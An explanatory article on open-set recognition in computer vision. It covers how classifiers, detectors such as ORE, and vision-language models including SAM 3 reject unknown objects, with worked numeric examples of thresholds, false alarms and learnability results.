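The horse gets low logits for all three categories, but it has four legs and a level back, so "chair" is the least bad match. Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, which are the same for both photographs. The 99.2% is the probability that the object is a chair if it belongs to one of the three categories. It doesn't measure whether the object belongs to any of them.

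Classifiers sometimes label unknown objects with low confidence. If the horse's logits were 4, 3 and 3, its highest probability would be 58%, so a rule that rejects anything below 90% would reject it.

### Limiting how far a category reaches

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the task its first formal definition. One of their examples is a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier at the time, that separates dogs from birds and frogs with a flat boundary. Everything on the dogs' side of the boundary counts as a dog, however little it resembles the training pictures, so a raccoon probably becomes a dog too. (The raccoon is unknown only because nobody put "raccoon" on the list, whereas open texture concerns the meaning of the words themselves.)

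Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all known examples open space. A category's open space risk is

(size of the open space that gets the label) / (size of all the space that gets the label).

Suppose a program recognises chairs by seat height alone. Its training chairs cover every height from 0.4 to 0.6 metres, and its only other training objects are footstools up to 0.2 metres high. If the boundary is halfway between the two groups, at 0.3 metres, the program labels everything above it a chair, including a shelf at 2 metres. Open space begins 0.1 metres from the nearest training chair. In a room 3 metres high, 2.3 of the 2.7 metres labelled as chair are therefore open space, so the risk is 85%.

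A second boundary at 0.8 metres reduces the range to 0.5 metres and the risk to 20%. Scheirer and colleagues used the same idea in their "1-vs-set machine", which adds a second boundary to a support vector machine. Moving the upper boundary down to 0.7 metres would eliminate the risk, but the program would then reject a bar chair with a seat at 0.75 metres. They therefore defined open-set recognition as minimising

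open space risk + λ × error on the training data,

where λ sets the balance between the two.

Neither term measures how well the program handles unusual chairs. A kneeling chair may be as far from the training chairs as a horse is, and the program would then reject both. Rejecting the chair is a mistake if the program's task is to name chairs, but it could still alert the developer to a gap in the training data.

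### Learning from rejected objects

Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, extended open-set recognition to a growing list of categories. Their system rejects unfamiliar pictures, a person labels them, and the system adds the new categories without retraining from scratch.

Their method, Nearest Non-Outlier, turns each picture into a list of numbers and represents each category by the average of its training pictures. If a new picture is at distance d from a category's average, its score for that category is proportional to

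1 − d/τ,

where τ is a cut-off distance. The picture gets the label with the highest score, unless no score is above zero, in which case it is unknown. With a τ of 10, a picture at distances of 4 from "chair" and 7 from "stool" scores 0.6 and 0.3, so it is a chair. A picture at distances of 12 and 15 scores −0.2 and −0.5, so the system rejects it. If a person then labels a batch of rejected pictures as horses, their average becomes a new category.

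Bendale and Boult also tried a threshold on softmax probabilities, which worked about as badly as having no rejection. In the version they used, a picture far from every category still gets a probability near 1 for the nearest one.

Bendale and Boult report an improvement of almost 74% over a similar classifier that couldn't reject anything, tested with 500 known and 500 unknown ImageNet categories. That classifier is easy to beat because it gets every unknown picture wrong. The more useful result may be how quickly their system can add categories. Initial training on 200 categories took 22 hours, but adding another only required computing an average.

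### A detector of unknown objects, step by step

In a photograph of a street, a system has to find an unknown object before it can reject it. Ordinary detectors learn not to. Their training photographs contain many objects that nobody labelled, and training teaches the detector to treat these as background. Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, built a detector called ORE to deal with this. It works as follows:

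1. One network proposes boxes that might contain an object of any kind and gives each an "objectness" score.
2. During training, ORE takes the highest-scoring boxes that don't overlap a labelled object and labels them "unknown". An unlabelled zebra can thus become a training example.
3. ORE keeps an average, or prototype, for each known category and one for "unknown". An object's loss is its distance from its own prototype plus a penalty for every other prototype closer than a set margin. If the margin is 10 and an object is 2 from its own prototype and 7 and 13 from two others, the loss is 2 + 3 + 0 = 5. Reducing this loss pulls each group together and pushes the groups apart.
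4. For a new object, ORE computes the free energy, −T × ln(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)), where T is a constant. With T = 1 and the logits in the table above, the energy is −12.0 for the dining chair and −4.0 for the horse. Softmax gave these two the same probabilities, but energy preserves the difference in their overall level.
5. ORE compares this energy with two curves, which the researchers fitted to the energies of known and unknown objects in a small validation set. If the value is more typical of the unknown objects, the label is "unknown".
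6. After people have named some of the unknown objects, ORE trains on the new categories. It then retrains on a stored set with at least 50 examples of each category, so that it doesn't lose the old ones.

Joseph and colleagues trained the detector ORE on 20 categories and tested it with objects from 60 others marked as unknown. A standard detector mislabelled 13,396 unknown objects as known categories, and ORE mislabelled 8,234. The two detectors were almost equally accurate on known objects. ORE correctly marked elephants and zebras as unknown but labelled one giraffe a horse. Even a detector that had labels for all the unknown categories made 7,080 errors of this kind, so ORE achieved about four fifths of the improvement possible with full labelling.

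The last step also mattered. When the standard detector learned a second group of categories without any stored examples, its score on the first 20 categories fell from 56 to 4, while ORE's score was still 52.

The fifth step is the weak point because fitting the curves requires labelled examples of unknown objects. *Open World Object Detection*, a 2024 survey, calls this weak supervision.

ORE also continued to train on those examples, according to *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022). Without that extra training, its score on known objects fell from 58.5 to 54.0 and it rejected many of those objects. Researchers still use energy for this purpose, as in *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (2026).

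### Missed unknowns and false alarms

All these methods need a cut-off between known and unknown. A stricter cut-off catches more unknown objects but also rejects more known ones. Suppose a system processes 10,000 objects, of which 100 are unknown. The table shows a hypothetical detector at three cut-offs, which reject 1%, 5% and 20% of the known objects.

| Cut-off | Unknowns caught | Unknowns missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
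|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50 | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| Strict | 95 | 5 | 1,980 | 5% |

Most alarms are false even with the lenient cut-off, because known objects are 99 times as common as unknown ones. If a tenth of the objects were unknown, the medium cut-off would catch 800 of them and raise 450 false alarms, so 64% of its alarms would be correct. A test with equal numbers of known and unknown objects can therefore make a detector look much more useful than it will be.

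The best cut-off depends on what happens after an alarm. A removal firm could easily have someone check 575 photographs out of 10,000, but a car that braked for one familiar object in 20 would be dangerous. The response to an alarm also has to be safe. Uber's car in Tempe had a label for unknown objects, but its software treated them as stationary.

### Better classifiers also reject better

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that much of the apparent progress in rejecting unknown pictures could come from better ordinary training. They measured rejection with AUROC, the probability that a random known picture gets a higher familiarity score than a random unknown one (50% for guessing).

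In one standard test, a network learns 20 categories and is then tested on pictures from those and 180 others. The published AUROC for a simple softmax threshold was 57.7%. Longer training, more varied image augmentation and similar changes raised it to 82.7%. Using the largest logit instead of the largest probability raised it only to 83.0%, although the same change added 3.5 points on another test. Vaze and colleagues also trained a leading specialised method with these improvements, and its average result was almost identical to that of the logit threshold.

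Across the standard tests, accuracy on known categories correlated with AUROC at 0.95. Among different network designs trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown categories similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate classifiers also have better-calibrated confidence, so their confidence is lower where they are likely to be wrong. That makes sense for difficult pictures of known objects, but better calibration on those doesn't guarantee low confidence for an unknown object such as a horse.

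Rejection was still far from reliable. A network with 79% accuracy on ImageNet had an AUROC of 78.7% for unknown categories that were less similar to the known ones and 72.8% for those that were more similar. If the scores for known and unknown pictures followed bell curves of equal width, a network with an AUROC of 72.8% would catch only about 22% of unknowns at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the example with 10,000 objects, it would catch 22 unknowns and raise 495 false alarms. Similarity mattered more than the number of unknown categories, since going from 1,000 to 10,000 of them lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. Vaze and colleagues warn that rejection is no reason to be careless about collecting representative training data.

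### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that whether a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones alone depends on which unknowns are possible. They call detection learnable if some method, given enough examples of the known categories, gets as close as desired to the lowest error its model can achieve on a mixture of known and unknown inputs. The same method must work for every combination of knowns and unknowns under consideration.

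Open-set recognition can't work for every combination of known and unknown categories if objects from the two can look the same. From directly above, a round stool looks like a round side table. If "stool" is on the list and "table" isn't, the best answer for such a picture depends on which object is more common where the system is used. Adding more training pictures can't settle this, because none of them show tables.

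Detection can be unlearnable even if known and unknown inputs never look the same. The extended version of the proof, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), gives three conditions that together rule it out:

- For every possible input, the model has some setting that rejects it.
- The model has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that it can divide into two groups in every possible way.
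- There is no limit to how many different inputs the model's settings can accept as known.

For fully connected neural networks, detection in this situation is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital pictures is finite, but far too large for this to help much.

Another positive result covers bounded inputs and known categories that can have only finitely many distributions. In this case, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of those distributions, a single setting of the model can come as close as desired to the best result on both the knowns and every possible set of unknowns. Chairs and horses might meet this condition, but stools and side tables seen from above don't.

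Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They proved that detection is learnable if every unknown is more than a fixed distance from all the knowns. In that case, a system that accepts only inputs within that distance of a training example will never accept an unknown, and it will reject fewer knowns as the examples accumulate. However, the number of examples needed may have no general upper limit unless the spread of the knowns is also limited.

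For everyday objects, it is doubtful that distance from the training examples separates members of a category from non-members. A sawhorse may well be closer to the training chairs than a kneeling chair is, in which case no cut-off distance would accept the kneeling chair and reject the sawhorse.

### Image-text models still choose from a list

An image-text model accepts any written label, but it compares each picture only with the labels the user supplies, so a picture can still match none of them. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested six such models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. Each model labelled every picture twice, first with all 1,000 names available and then without the correct one. Every answer in the second round was therefore wrong, and the researchers could check whether the models' confidence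 was lower than in the first.

A softmax threshold that kept 95% of CLIP's correct answers also accepted about 34,000 of the 50,000 wrong ones. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of the accepted answers correct kept only 3.4% of CLIP's correct answers, and at most 11.1% of any model's.

Miller and colleagues then added labels to catch unknown objects. Meaningless words such as "braxl" worked best overall. With 2,500 of them, the model ImageBind mislabelled 22,872 pictures in the second round instead of 50,000, but its accuracy in the first round fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. This trade-off may be worthwhile if half the pictures show unknown objects. If only 100 in 10,000 do, the extra labels prevent about 54 wrong answers but lose about 840 correct ones.

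The results for detectors were less consistent. Most of the seven that Miller and colleagues tested already had a built-in "background" label, yet they still produced between 100,000 and 1.5 million wrong detections on 4,952 pictures, though many had low scores. Adding 100 random embeddings to OV-DETR removed about three quarters of its errors and only 7% of its correct detections. The same change to Detic removed all its errors but reduced its correct detections from 14,670 to 371.

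Adding real category names related to those in ImageNet didn't solve the problem either. It made the classifiers less accurate and worse at rejection. Supplying every noun in the dictionary would prevent some omissions, but each picture could then match many more wrong labels.

### How SAM 3 decides that something is absent

Open-vocabulary detectors find objects that match a written phrase, and open-vocabulary segmenters also trace their outlines. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that does both, given one short phrase at a time, such as "yellow school bus". One part of the model estimates the probability that the named thing is anywhere in the picture. Another part scores each candidate object, assuming the named thing is present. Each candidate's final score is the product of the two, and in the main tests only candidates with a final score above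 0.5 count.

Suppose the phrase is "kneeling chair" and the picture shows an office chair. If the office chair scores 0.9 as a candidate but the probability of presence is 0.3, the final score is 0.27 and the model returns nothing. If the probability of presence were 0.8, the final score would be 0.72 and the model would outline the wrong chair.

Each phrase gets its own probability, so "chair", "stool" and "ladder" can all score low. But separate scores aren't enough by themselves. SigLIP, one of the models Miller and colleagues tested, also scores each label separately, and its confidence scores were no better for detecting wrong answers than those of the best softmax models.

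Training on "hard negatives" made a larger difference. These are phrases for things that are absent from a picture but likely to be found by the model by mistake. Carion and colleagues scored decisions about presence on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In shorter training runs, 30 hard negatives per picture raised the score from 0.44 to 0.68, while the separate presence score raised it from 0.77 to 0.82 in another comparison. The full model scored 0.82 and people scored 0.94. If half the phrases were present and both kinds of error were equally common, these scores would mean that 91% and 97% of decisions were correct.

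SAM 3 scored 54.1 on a measure that combines judging whether an object is present with outlining it. People scored 72.8, the strongest earlier detector 24.6, and Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash 13.0. Part of SAM 3's lead over the other models may come from training data that the researchers built in much the same way as the test. On LVIS, an older test of object detection, SAM 3 scored 53.6, only slightly ahead of the detector DINO-X at 52.4.

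A system that can report that a named object is absent may still fail to notice an object that nobody named. If a car's software checked only for vehicles, pedestrians and cones, it could correctly report that all three were absent and give no warning about a horse in the road. ORE's "unknown" boxes address this case, at least in principle.

SAM 3 shortens Bendale and Boult's cycle of rejecting, labelling and learning. A user can draw a box around an object the model missed, and the model then looks for similar ones without retraining. In a simulation, three such corrections raised the combined score 21.6 points above what the phrase alone achieved. *CASE* (2026) likewise uses positive and negative visual examples to specify what a model should outline.

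Models can also do some of the labelling. Carion and colleagues left food and drink out of SAM 3's training data, then trained it on food and drink labels that SAM 3 had produced and other models had checked. With enough of these labels, it performed as well as it did with labels that people had helped to make. But if the model misses an object, such as a kneeling chair, a person still has to notice the mistake and draw the box.
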